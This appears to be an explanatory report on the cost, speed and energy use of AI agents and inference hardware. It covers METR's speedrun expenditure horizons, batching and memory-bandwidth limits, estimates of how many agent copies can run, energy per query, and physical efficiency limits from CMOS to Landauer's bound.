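METR measured the expenditure horizons of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that a 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 when humans do the work, based on interviews with two frequent contributors and an AI model's estimates. It then spent more than $10,000 running six agents. Their horizons were between zero and $3,000, so even the best agent was better value than humans only up to an improvement of about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1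 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant ones.

In most runs, 70–90% of the money went on computing time for the agents' experiments, so free tokens would have cut the bill by only 10–30%. METR thinks a more efficient set-up could cut costs substantially, but probably wouldn't increase the largest improvement the agents achieved. The main obstacle in work like this is that the agents run out of good ideas.

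A company should switch from the agent to people before the crossing point, once the next dollar buys more improvement from people, even if the agent is still ahead at the same total spending. METR's method doesn't cover people and agents working together, which could be better than either alone.

Resolving the dispute between Ord and Greenblatt would require similar data for a wide range of tasks. Evaluators would have to record the actual cost of every run, including failures, and what people would charge for the same task. Plotting the ratio of AI cost to human cost against release date would show whether new models reach their horizons at a rising share of human cost. Evaluators would have to test each model at several budgets, because returns to spending can follow different patterns or no consistent pattern, as METR (2026) notes in another paper on measuring ability. To find out how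 quickly the cost then falls, they would have to repeat the same tasks with later models and update the token counts each month, as Zhu recommends.

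## How hardware limits speed and the number of copies

The cost of an agent's work depends partly on how busy it keeps the chips, and a chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for data. Before the chip can do the arithmetic of a forward pass, it has to fetch the model's parameters, or weights, from memory. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move from memory to the arithmetic circuits, limits how fast one copy of a model can generate text. Bandwidth and memory size together limit how many copies a chip can run.

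### One stream of text

Take a model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each, so that the weights fill 100 gigabytes (GB). The chip has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) per second and performs 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If it writes a single text, it needs

100 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 12.5 milliseconds per token

or 80 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes 0.04 milliseconds of that, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99% of the time.

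The example chip resembles Nvidia's GB200. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 GB200s has a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second and performs 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 8 terabytes per second and 10^16 FLOP/s per chip. The FLOP/s figures are for half-byte numbers, and chips usually perform about half as many operations per second on one-byte numbers.

When a model reads a prompt, by contrast, it has all the input tokens from the start, so it can process thousands of them in one pass and use each weight thousands of times per fetch from memory. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits how fast a model reads a prompt, while memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it generates output.

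Comparing Nvidia's H200 with the older H100 gives a rough test of how much memory speed matters, because the two have the same processor but the H200 has more and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* puts the H200's throughput at up to 1.9 times the H100's on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This is a best case, and some of the gain probably came from the larger memory, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

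### Sharing each fetch among many users

An operator can use the idle circuits by having the chip generate many texts at once. The texts that the chip advances together in one pass are called a batch. The chip fetches the weights once per pass, regardless of the batch's size.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip does for each byte it fetches. In the example, each stream takes 2 FLOP per weight, so a batch of b streams has an intensity of 2b. The chip can do 625 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte (5 × 10^15 ÷ 8 × 10^12). Fetching and arithmetic therefore take the same time when 2b = 625, which is a batch of about 310 streams.

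| Batch | Tokens per second, each stream | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 31 | 80 | 2,480 |
| 310 | 80 | 24,800 |
| 620 | 40 | 25,000 |

The hardware can run up to 310 streams at full speed. Beyond that, additional users share the same total of 25,000 tokens a second, so each stream slows down. An operator with only enough traffic for a batch of 31 pays about ten times as much per token as one who can fill a batch of 310, which gives large providers an advantage over anyone running the same model privately.

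### Why long texts shrink the batch

So far the example has left out attention. To relate a new token to earlier ones, the model needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The software stores them in a key-value cache in memory so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. All the streams in a batch share the weights, but each needs its own cache, except that streams whose texts begin with the same words can share the cached results for those words.

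Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, needs about 280 megabytes to cache 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. Kimi's form of attention compresses what it stores, so many other models need much more. If the example model needs the same cache per token and the chip has 288 GB of memory, like Nvidia's GB300, the model's 100 GB of weights leave 188 GB for caches.

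| Tokens in each stream's text | Cache per stream | Streams that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 GB | 670 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 GB | 53 |
| 1 million | 35 GB | 5 |

With texts of 100,000 tokens, the memory has room for only 53 streams, far fewer than the 310 in the earlier example. The chip also has to read every cache on every pass. Reading the whole memory takes 36 milliseconds, so each stream gets about 28 tokens a second. The total is about 1,500 tokens a second instead of 25,000.

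Long prompts also use up a chip's arithmetic capacity. Operators often have the chip process new prompts in pieces while it writes for other users, which uses circuits that would otherwise sit idle. Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 rack serving Kimi reaches its arithmetic limit at about 870 users when prompts are 8,000 tokens long and replies are 1,000. With 25,000-token prompts, it reaches the limit at 130 users, because attention takes far more arithmetic on longer texts.

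Real systems fall short of these calculations. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their listed arithmetic rate and 30% of their listed bandwidth. Each token also took a further 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because chips spend time exchanging data with one another. These corrections lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack on the shorter prompts from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

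The text an agent processes gets especially long because tool results accumulate in it. The benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with requests that average 27,000 input tokens and reach 131,000. Most of an agent's input is text that the model has already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that cached prompts made up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

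Taking these tokens from a cache saves most of the arithmetic, but the cache still takes up memory between turns. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes how operators move caches to slower memory or to disk when the fast memory fills up. Operators must then move the caches back efficiently and send each conversation to the machines that already hold its cache.

### Speed against total output

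With long texts, an operator has to choose between fast streams and many streams. Call the bandwidth B, the size of the weights W and the size of each cache c. A batch of b streams, each writing s tokens a second, reads the weights and all b caches s times a second, which uses the whole bandwidth when

s × (W + b × c) = B

The total output is b × s, and rearranging gives

total tokens per second = (B − s × W) ÷ c

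Total output therefore falls linearly as the speed of each stream increases. The table shows this relationship for texts of 100,000 tokens on the example chip.

| Tokens per second, each stream | Streams | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 | 1,430 |
| 40 | 29 | 1,140 |
| 60 | 10 | 570 |
| 75 | 2 | 140 |

Raising each agent's speed from 30 to 60 tokens a second halves the time it spends writing, but the chip can then run only a fifth as many agents.

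The same formula explains why comparisons between chips vary so much. A chip with twice the bandwidth of an older one, and enough memory to use it, could run 2.6 times as many streams at 30 tokens a second. At 75 tokens a second it could run 17 times as many, because the older chip is close to its maximum speed and has almost no bandwidth left for a second stream.

Nvidia claims that its Vera Rubin racks produce up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 racks when both serve each user 160 tokens a second. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index gives the Vera Rubin chip only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens in its cache. Nvidia's figure is per megawatt and Epoch AI's is per chip,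 but the high speed in Nvidia's comparison probably explains much of the gap.

Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced this index because FLOP/s doesn't measure memory or the links between chips. On the index, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, a much bigger lead than it has in peak arithmetic. The index is calculated, not measured, and a GB300's measured throughput on the Kimi K3 model was about half of what the index predicted.

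The difference is even larger in measured results for agents. AA-AgentPerf counts how many agents a system can serve at set speeds. At 20 tokens a second, one megawatt of GB300s served about 61,000 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, while one megawatt of H200s served about 2,600, according to *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026). Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200.

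Memory size is probably part of the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 GB even at half a byte each, so a machine with eight H200s has little room left for caches. The set-up also favoured the newer chip, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200s and warns that they may be able to perform better.

### Splitting a model over several chips

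An operator can exceed 80 tokens a second in the example by dividing the weights among several chips, which then fetch their parts at the same time. But a model works through its layers in order, and the chips have to combine their partial results several times in each layer before any can continue.

Epoch AI's simplified model of this process assumes four such exchanges per layer, each taking 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) for n chips. If the example model has 80 layers, then

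milliseconds per token = 0.64 × (√n − 1) + 12.5 ÷ n

| Chips | Fetching weights, ms | Exchanging results, ms | Tokens per second, each stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 266 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 382 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 214 |

This set-up is fastest with twelve chips, when it writes about 380 tokens a second. Buying more chips would slow it down, because the time they spend waiting for one another would grow by more than the fetching time would fall.

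With short texts and a batch of 310, the twelve chips together produce about 118,000 tokens a second, or 9,900 each, which is 40% of what each could produce alone. Each token therefore takes 2.5 times as much chip time. In practice chip time per token rises more steeply, because this version of the model assumes that the links between chips can carry unlimited data. The operator also has to use smaller batches to keep the data exchanges between chips short.

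Maximum speed has improved slowly from one generation of chips to the next. In a fuller version of its model, Epoch AI calculated that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could write at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. At a fixed cost per token, each generation raised the speed by about 25%. Improvement was slow because faster memory doesn't shorten the exchanges between chips, and this still applies now that those three chips are old.

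A few companies avoid the memory bottleneck by building memory into the processor. Groq's chip moves data at 150 terabytes a second, according to *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*. But each chip holds very little data, so a large model has to be spread over a great many of them.

### Guessing ahead and using fewer weights

Speculative decoding can produce more than one token each time the large model's weights are fetched from memory. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as it does when reading a prompt. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails and replaces that one. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the output follows the same probabilities as if the large model had generated every token.

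If the small model drafts k tokens and each passes with probability a, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − a^k) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens. With four drafted tokens and an 80% pass rate, that is 2.95. The example chip could then write up to 236 tokens a second in one stream instead of 80, minus the time for drafting.

Speculative decoding works because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity. Checking four tokens per stream takes four times as much arithmetic, so the circuits are fully busy at a batch of about 80 streams instead of 310. Beyond that point, rejected tokens use up capacity that other users need. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about three times for writing alone, and 1.6 to 2 times when reading the prompts is included.

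Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, reduce arithmetic instead, because each token uses only a few of their blocks of weights, called experts. But different streams use different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen evenly and independently, the expected share that a batch of b streams uses is

1 − (31/32)^b

This is 3% for one stream, 27% for ten and 96% for a hundred.

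If only a tenth of the example model's parameters were active, the chip's arithmetic would allow 250,000 tokens a second instead of 25,000. Reaching that speed would take a batch of about 3,100, because the chip would still have to fetch nearly all the weights on every pass. With long texts, the caches would fill the memory long before the batch got that large. Sparse models like this one therefore suit operators with many users and many chips, but for agents with long texts, much of the saving in arithmetic goes unused.

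### Steps that must wait for others

More chips can run more streams, but within one stream each token depends on those before it. At 100 tokens a second, a stream produces 360,000 tokens an hour, or about 60 million a week. The MirrorCode benchmark allows attempts of seven days and 10 billion tokens. An agent could use that many tokens in a week only if nearly all of them were text it re-read, or if it ran many streams at once.

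Generated and re-read tokens have to be counted separately. Suppose an agent's record shows 100 million tokens, of which 95 million came from the cache, 3 million were new input and 2 million were text it wrote. At 100 tokens a second, the writing takes 5.6 hours. Treating all 100 million as generated would give 11.6 days. The cached tokens add little time but take up memory throughout.

Dividing the work among several agents helps only with the parts that don't depend on one another. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, states how much. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest can't, the job gets faster by a factor of

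1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

If 40% of a job can be split among workers, ten workers finish it 1.6 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than 1.7 times as fast.

Faster writing doesn't help while an agent waits for a test, a download or an experiment. The next table uses a ten-hour task as an example. The agent spends four hours on writing that several agents could share, two on writing where each step builds on the last, and four waiting for experiments.

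| Change | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| 10 agents | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited agents | 6 | 1.7 |
| Tokens 10 times as fast | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Both 10 agents and faster tokens | 4.2 | 2.4 |

Even if an agent could write instantly, it would still have four hours of experiments to run. It could run some of them at the same time if it had enough machines and didn't need one result to plan the next.

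SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes recorded coding-agent sessions in which a main conversation starts several others, waits for them to finish and then resumes. The main conversation can't resume until the slowest of the others finishes.

Amdahl's law also assumes that dividing a job and combining the results takes no time. In a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. An organisation that doubles its number of agents may therefore get much less than double the progress on a single project, though it could get close to double across many unrelated ones.

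### How many copies can run

The number of copies that can write at once is the total output divided by the speed of each copy. With texts of 100,000 tokens, the example chip can run 48 copies at 30 tokens a second or two copies at 75. A million of these chips could run 48 million slow copies or 2 million fast ones, so an estimate of the number of copies is of little use without a speed and a text length.

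The number of streams of text that the same chips can produce at once depends heavily on prompt length. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, could serve Kimi K2.6 at 35 or more tokens a second per user and write a total of 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, or 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. At 35 tokens a second per stream, that is at most 570 million streams with the short prompts and 14 million with the long ones. The lower figure is too pessimistic for most agents, because it is calculated as if the model processed all 128,000 tokens afresh for every 1,000 it writes.

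One running copy may do more or less work than one human worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from late 2025, estimated how much human work OpenAI's chips could do on tasks that AI can handle. It assumed that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, running at 5–30% utilisation, and that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. It combined the resulting estimate with one based on ChatGPT's message counts to get about 19 trillion tokens a day.

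Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many human workers OpenAI's token output equals. The first is based on the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make the output equal to 80 million workers. The second is based on METR's tests, in which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. This gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining both methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

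The conversion based on METR's tests is more informative because it compares tokens with finished work instead of assuming that a token of model output equals a token of human thought. By this conversion, a copy that writes 20 tokens a second (72,000 an hour) does between 4 and 43 minutes of human work in an hour. At 100 tokens a second, it does between 22 minutes and 3.6 hours. These figures apply only to tasks the model can do, and they would be too low if the token counts included re-read text.

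More recent estimates start from memory. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many GB300-equivalents could be supplied by the fast memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each could run. They estimated that 33 million to 171 million agents could run at once using today's best models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the benchmark's 57.5 agents per GB300, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, each of which could run only one to five agents using the best models.

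Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so Li and Bye equate the agents running the best models with 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Their estimate counts an agent's hour as equal to a person's, though they note that the quality of agents' work varies and that agents can work much faster than people. It also assumes that all the chips are in service and running agents, but construction delays could leave some idle.

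One laboratory would have only part of this capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the three split 25% equally, each could run about 3 million to 14 million agents on its best models. A company that used only 44% of its chips for inference, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, could run 1.2 million to 6.3 million. The leading companies' share may grow, which would raise these numbers.

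Some forecasts assume that AI copies will be both numerous and fast. In a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted millions of instances working at 10 to 100 times human speed on the computers used to train the model. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects a leading company to run about a million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking at 500 words a second, using 6% of its compute. That is about 670 tokens a second, well above the maximum of 380 in the twelve-chip example. The forecast assumes much more efficient algorithms and mostly specialised inference chips. Even at that speed, each copy would have to wait for its experiments to finish.

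## Energy per answer and the physical limits of efficiency

Published estimates of the electricity an AI system uses per answer range from about 0.25 watt-hours (Wh) to 50 Wh. Most of this variation comes from differences in the kind of request, but the estimates also differ in which parts of the data centre they include.

### What each estimate includes

For a short chatbot exchange, the estimates are close together. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, put the median at 0.31 Wh per query for models with over 200 billion parameters, with the middle half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, started from the power a server draws:

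energy per query = server power × PUE × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A busy server with eight H100 chips draws about 7.1 kilowatts. At a PUE of 1.2, an answer of 300 output tokens uses 0.31 Wh if the server writes about 2,300 tokens a second across all its users.

Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. That share can easily match the energy used to generate the answer. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), training xAI's Grok 4 took about 0.31 terawatt-hours. Spread over a trillion answers, that adds 0.3 Wh to each. At its mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion queries a day, ChatGPT would take 13 months to give that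 many answers. A less popular model's training energy is spread over far fewer answers.

The highest estimate, about 50 Wh for a request to an agent whose model uses reasoning, comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). The estimate is based on benchmark measurements of an open model with 70 billion parameters, which used 0.05 Wh for a text answer with reasoning off and 7.6 Wh with it on. The agent in the estimate calls the model four to six times. Reasoning therefore accounts for most of the thousandfold gap between a short answer and an agent's request, and the repeated calls account for only a factor of six or seven.

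| Estimate | Wh | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Measurement across Google's own machines |
| Oviedo and colleagues, median query | 0.31 | Servers and cooling, no training |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | OpenAI gave no breakdown |
| Ostrovsky, 100-word message | 0.6 | The answer and a share of development |
| Spencer and Singh, agent with reasoning | 50 | GPUs only |

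The 50 Wh figure could be far too high or far too low. It could be too high because the benchmark does not reproduce the conditions of an efficient commercial service. Oviedo and colleagues found that one such measurement, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, was 11 times their own estimate for busy servers. It could be too low because many agents run on larger models and make dozens or hundreds of calls. Spencer and Singh offer the number only as an order of magnitude.

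### Where a data centre's power goes

The IEA's figure also leaves out more than half of the electricity, because it covers only the GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a server with Nvidia's GB200 chips draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone. Other computing equipment multiplies this by 1.14, and cooling and other overheads multiply it by another 1.4. The whole site therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which use 41% of the total.

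| Use | Share of site power, rounded |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as ordinary processors | 22% |
| Switches and management machines | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion | 29% |

These shares apply at peak load and come mostly from Nvidia's specifications. Averaged over a year, the best large sites have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 instead of 1.4, according to Spencer and Singh. At 1.15, about half of the power would go to the GPUs. Removing all the overhead that PUE measures would save 29% of the site's power at peak and less on average, which limits how much better cooling can help.

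With Epoch AI's overheads included, a request that uses 50 Wh on the GPUs uses 122 Wh across the whole site. The next table shows what one gigawatt can serve in an hour.

| Requests | Wh each | Served by 1 gigawatt in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot queries, all at the median | 0.31 | 3.2 billion |
| Chatbot queries, realistic average | 0.73 | 1.4 billion |
| The same, if one in ten is long | 1.7 | 590 million |
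| Agent requests with reasoning, GPUs only | 50 | 20 million |
| The same, whole site | 122 | 8 million |

The first row is too optimistic because the median query is shorter than the mean. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that a billion queries take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, a figure that also allows for spare machines and uneven demand during the day.

At that average, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries would take about 0.7 terawatt-hours a year. Our World in Data puts the 2025 consumption of AI-focused data centres at 155 terawatt-hours, more than 200 times as much. Ordinary chat therefore accounts for little of AI's electricity use. Spencer and Singh make a similar calculation and point out that no company that publishes energy per query has said how it will divide its planned capacity among training, video, agents and other uses.

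### Why long answers cost more per token

A GPU draws much of its full power even when it is serving few requests, so each token takes more energy when fewer requests share that power. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found that going from one request to 16 at a time cut energy per token by a factor of 12.6 for a small sparse model with very short outputs.

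The example chip in the previous section generated 25,000 tokens a second with short texts but 1,500 with texts of 100,000 tokens, because long texts leave room for fewer requests. If the chip draws 1,000 watts in both cases, the energy per token rises from 0.04 joules to 0.67. The real increase would be somewhat smaller, because the chip draws less power when its arithmetic circuits are idle.

A second cause is that requests differ in length. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) notes that when a group of requests starts together, the short ones finish first, so the last tokens of the long ones may come from a nearly empty batch on a chip that still draws a lot of power.

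Measurements of two DeepSeek models that share the same base fit this account. On Nvidia's B200 chips, V3's answers averaged 8,968 tokens and used 3.32 Wh each, while R1's averaged 11,287 tokens and used 7.45 Wh each. R1 used 2.2 times the energy for 26% more tokens. *Where Do the Joules Go?* found that R1 runs out of memory before it has enough requests to keep its GPUs fully busy. The runs may have differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap.

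Oviedo and colleagues' own estimate seems to contradict this. In their simulation, answers with a median of 5,000 tokens used 3.91 Wh, 13 times the energy for about 17 times the tokens. But they had no throughput data beyond 4,000 tokens and assumed throughput stays constant after that. They say this probably makes the estimate too low for very long answers.

Long inputs also increase the energy used per query. Our World in Data cites Epoch AI estimates of 2.5 Wh for a query with 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh for one with 75,000. Ten times the text takes 16 times the energy because the computation for attention grows faster than the length of the input.

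### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Spencer and Singh put the improvement at 30–40% a year over the past decade, and say the gains are gradually slowing as transistors get harder to shrink.

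Part of the improvement comes from using numbers with fewer bits. The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so a 4-bit multiplication could ideally use a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Actual gains are smaller because chips also use energy for much besides multiplication. Oviedo and colleagues cite an average 1.7-fold throughput gain when going from 16 bits to 8. Some models already store their parameters in 4 bits, which can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit.

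New generations of chips also do more computation per watt. A B200 can generate 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per second as an H100 on a large Llama model, but it draws more power. At the same number format, it does 47–82% more arithmetic per watt. The two generations came out about two years apart, so efficiency rose 21–35% a year.

Better packaging saves energy by putting memory closer to the processor. On modern chips, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and fetching one bit from memory takes about 5, according to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as one calculation with it. Stacking memory on top of the processor shortens the distance, but it concentrates the heat and makes the chip harder to manufacture.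 Spencer and Singh expect optical links between chips, which use less energy than electrical ones, from around 2027 or 2028.

Energy per answer has fallen much faster than more efficient chips alone would allow. Google reported a 33-fold reduction in energy per prompt in the year to May 2025. If chips contributed a factor of 1.4, the remaining factor of about 24 came mainly from better models and more efficient ways of running them.

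### What present chip technology can reach

Almost all processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits from pairs of transistors that switch on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a tiny amount of electricity, and the chip loses nearly all of that energy as heat. Ho and colleagues estimated how small this loss could become. Their formula for the energy of one operation is

energy = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

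The first term covers the transistors, where Q is the energy lost per switch and N is the number of switches. The second covers the wires that connect them, where C is a wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds per volt), L is the wire's length and V is the voltage. The researchers assumed one wire per switch.

| Quantity | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
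| Switches per 4-bit operation, N | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre, C | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Length of each wire, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

In the middle of these ranges (on a logarithmic scale), the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew many combinations from the full ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit operations, this is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. At 40% a year, chips would reach it in

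ln 207 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years

or around 2038, since the H100 came out in 2022. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in each direction (one standard deviation), which moves the date by about five years either way.

The conversion may understate the gap, because it assumes that going from 16 bits to 4 makes an operation 16 times as efficient, and actual chips gain less. A Blackwell chip that performs 10^16 four-bit operations a second at 1,000 watts gets 10^13 operations per joule, 1/470 of the limit. Between the last two chip generations, efficiency at a fixed number format rose by 21–35% a year. If it kept rising at that rate, closing the gap would take 20 to 32 years.

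Language models may fall well short of this limit, because it mostly excludes the energy used to fetch numbers from memory outside the processor. At the limit, one operation takes about 2 × 10^-16 joules. Fetching a 4-bit parameter at today's 5 picojoules per bit takes about 90,000 times as much. Arithmetic would use more energy than fetching only if the chip used each fetched parameter for more than about 47,000 texts, compared with a batch of about 310 in the earlier example. Most of the future gain in energy per answer therefore depends on reducing the energy used for memory access.

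The limit also sets a minimum cost for computation, however cheap chips become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 10^26 operations costs about $2 million at the H100's listed efficiency and would cost about $10,000 at Ho and colleagues' limit.

### Landauer's bound and reversible computing

A more basic limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. A stored bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it forces it into one known state. That reduces the disorder of the memory, so thermodynamics requires at least an equal increase elsewhere, in the form of heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is

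kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21, which is the value of kT without the factor ln 2.

Cooling the chip lowers the bound but doesn't save energy overall. At 3 kelvin the bound is 100 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat back up to room temperature, so the total is the same as without cooling.

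Conventional chips can't operate at the bound, because random thermal motion would keep flipping their bits. Ho and colleagues therefore put the energy per switch at about 10 to 350 times the bound, and the wires add more. If each switch in their estimate erased one bit, the bound for an operation with 300 switches would be 8.6 × 10^-19 joules, about 250 times less than the CMOS limit.

| Limit | Gain over the H100 | Years at 40% | Years at 30% |
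|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, low estimate | 41 | 11 | 14 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 207 | 16 | 20 |
| CMOS, high estimate | 1,040 | 21 | 26 |
| Landauer, 3,000 erased bits per operation | 5,100 | 25 | 33 |
| Landauer, 300 erased bits | 51,000 | 32 | 41 |
| Landauer, 30 erased bits | 510,000 | 39 | 50 |

The figures in the Landauer rows would require a technology that replaces CMOS and keeps improving at the same rate, and physics does not guarantee that rate.

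Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle calculate without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate doesn't keep the information about which. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. After finishing a calculation, a reversible computer can copy the answer and run the steps backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state without erasing information. Reversible computing has no fixed minimum energy per step, but it takes more steps and more memory than ordinary computing.

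The circuits would also have to charge and discharge their wires slowly to recover the charge on them. The energy lost per operation is roughly inversely proportional to the time the operation takes, so halving the loss means running at half speed and buying twice as many chips for the same output. At the prices Ho and colleagues used, an H100 cost $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000, so it would not be worth buying a second chip to save $1,500 of electricity. Reversible computing would become attractive only if chips got much cheaper relative to power, or if an operator could not get more power at a reasonable price. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of the hardware.

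### The brain's 20 watts

Comparing energy use on the same task is one way to test the common claim that AI hardware is extremely wasteful next to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's conversion from METR's tests. Oviedo and colleagues' figure for long answers is about 0.78 Wh per thousand tokens, which gives 78 to 780 Wh per task. A brain uses 20 Wh in an hour, so the model uses roughly 4 to 40 times as much. If hardware efficiency improves by 40% a year, that gap would close in 4 to 11 years, well before the central CMOS limit.

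This comparison applies only to tasks the model can do, and it combines a token count from one model with energy estimates for others. The result also depends on what is included, as it does for chatbot queries. A brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts at rest. Electricity use in the European Union averages 17,000 Wh per person per day, 35 times what a brain uses.

Comparing operations per joule is much less reliable, because nobody knows how many chip operations it would take to match a brain. The table compares three assumed values with the Blackwell chip's 10^13 4-bit operations per joule.

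| Assumed brain operations per second | Operations per joule | Relative to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.05 times |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 500 times |

At the lowest value, the chip is already 20 times as efficient as the brain, but at the highest, the brain's efficiency is slightly above Ho and colleagues' central limit for CMOS.

The brain does a person's mental work on 20 watts at body temperature, so Landauer's bound doesn't rule out a physical system that can do this. This doesn't prove that a conventional chip could do the same, because the brain stores information where it processes it, which avoids much of the energy that chips spend fetching data, and its signals are far slower than a chip's.

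The brain also operates far above Landauer's bound. If its roughly 10^14 connections each carry one signal a second on average, each signal takes about 2 × 10^-13 joules, which is about 70 million times the bound. The brain's low power use must therefore come from how it is organised and how much each signal contributes.

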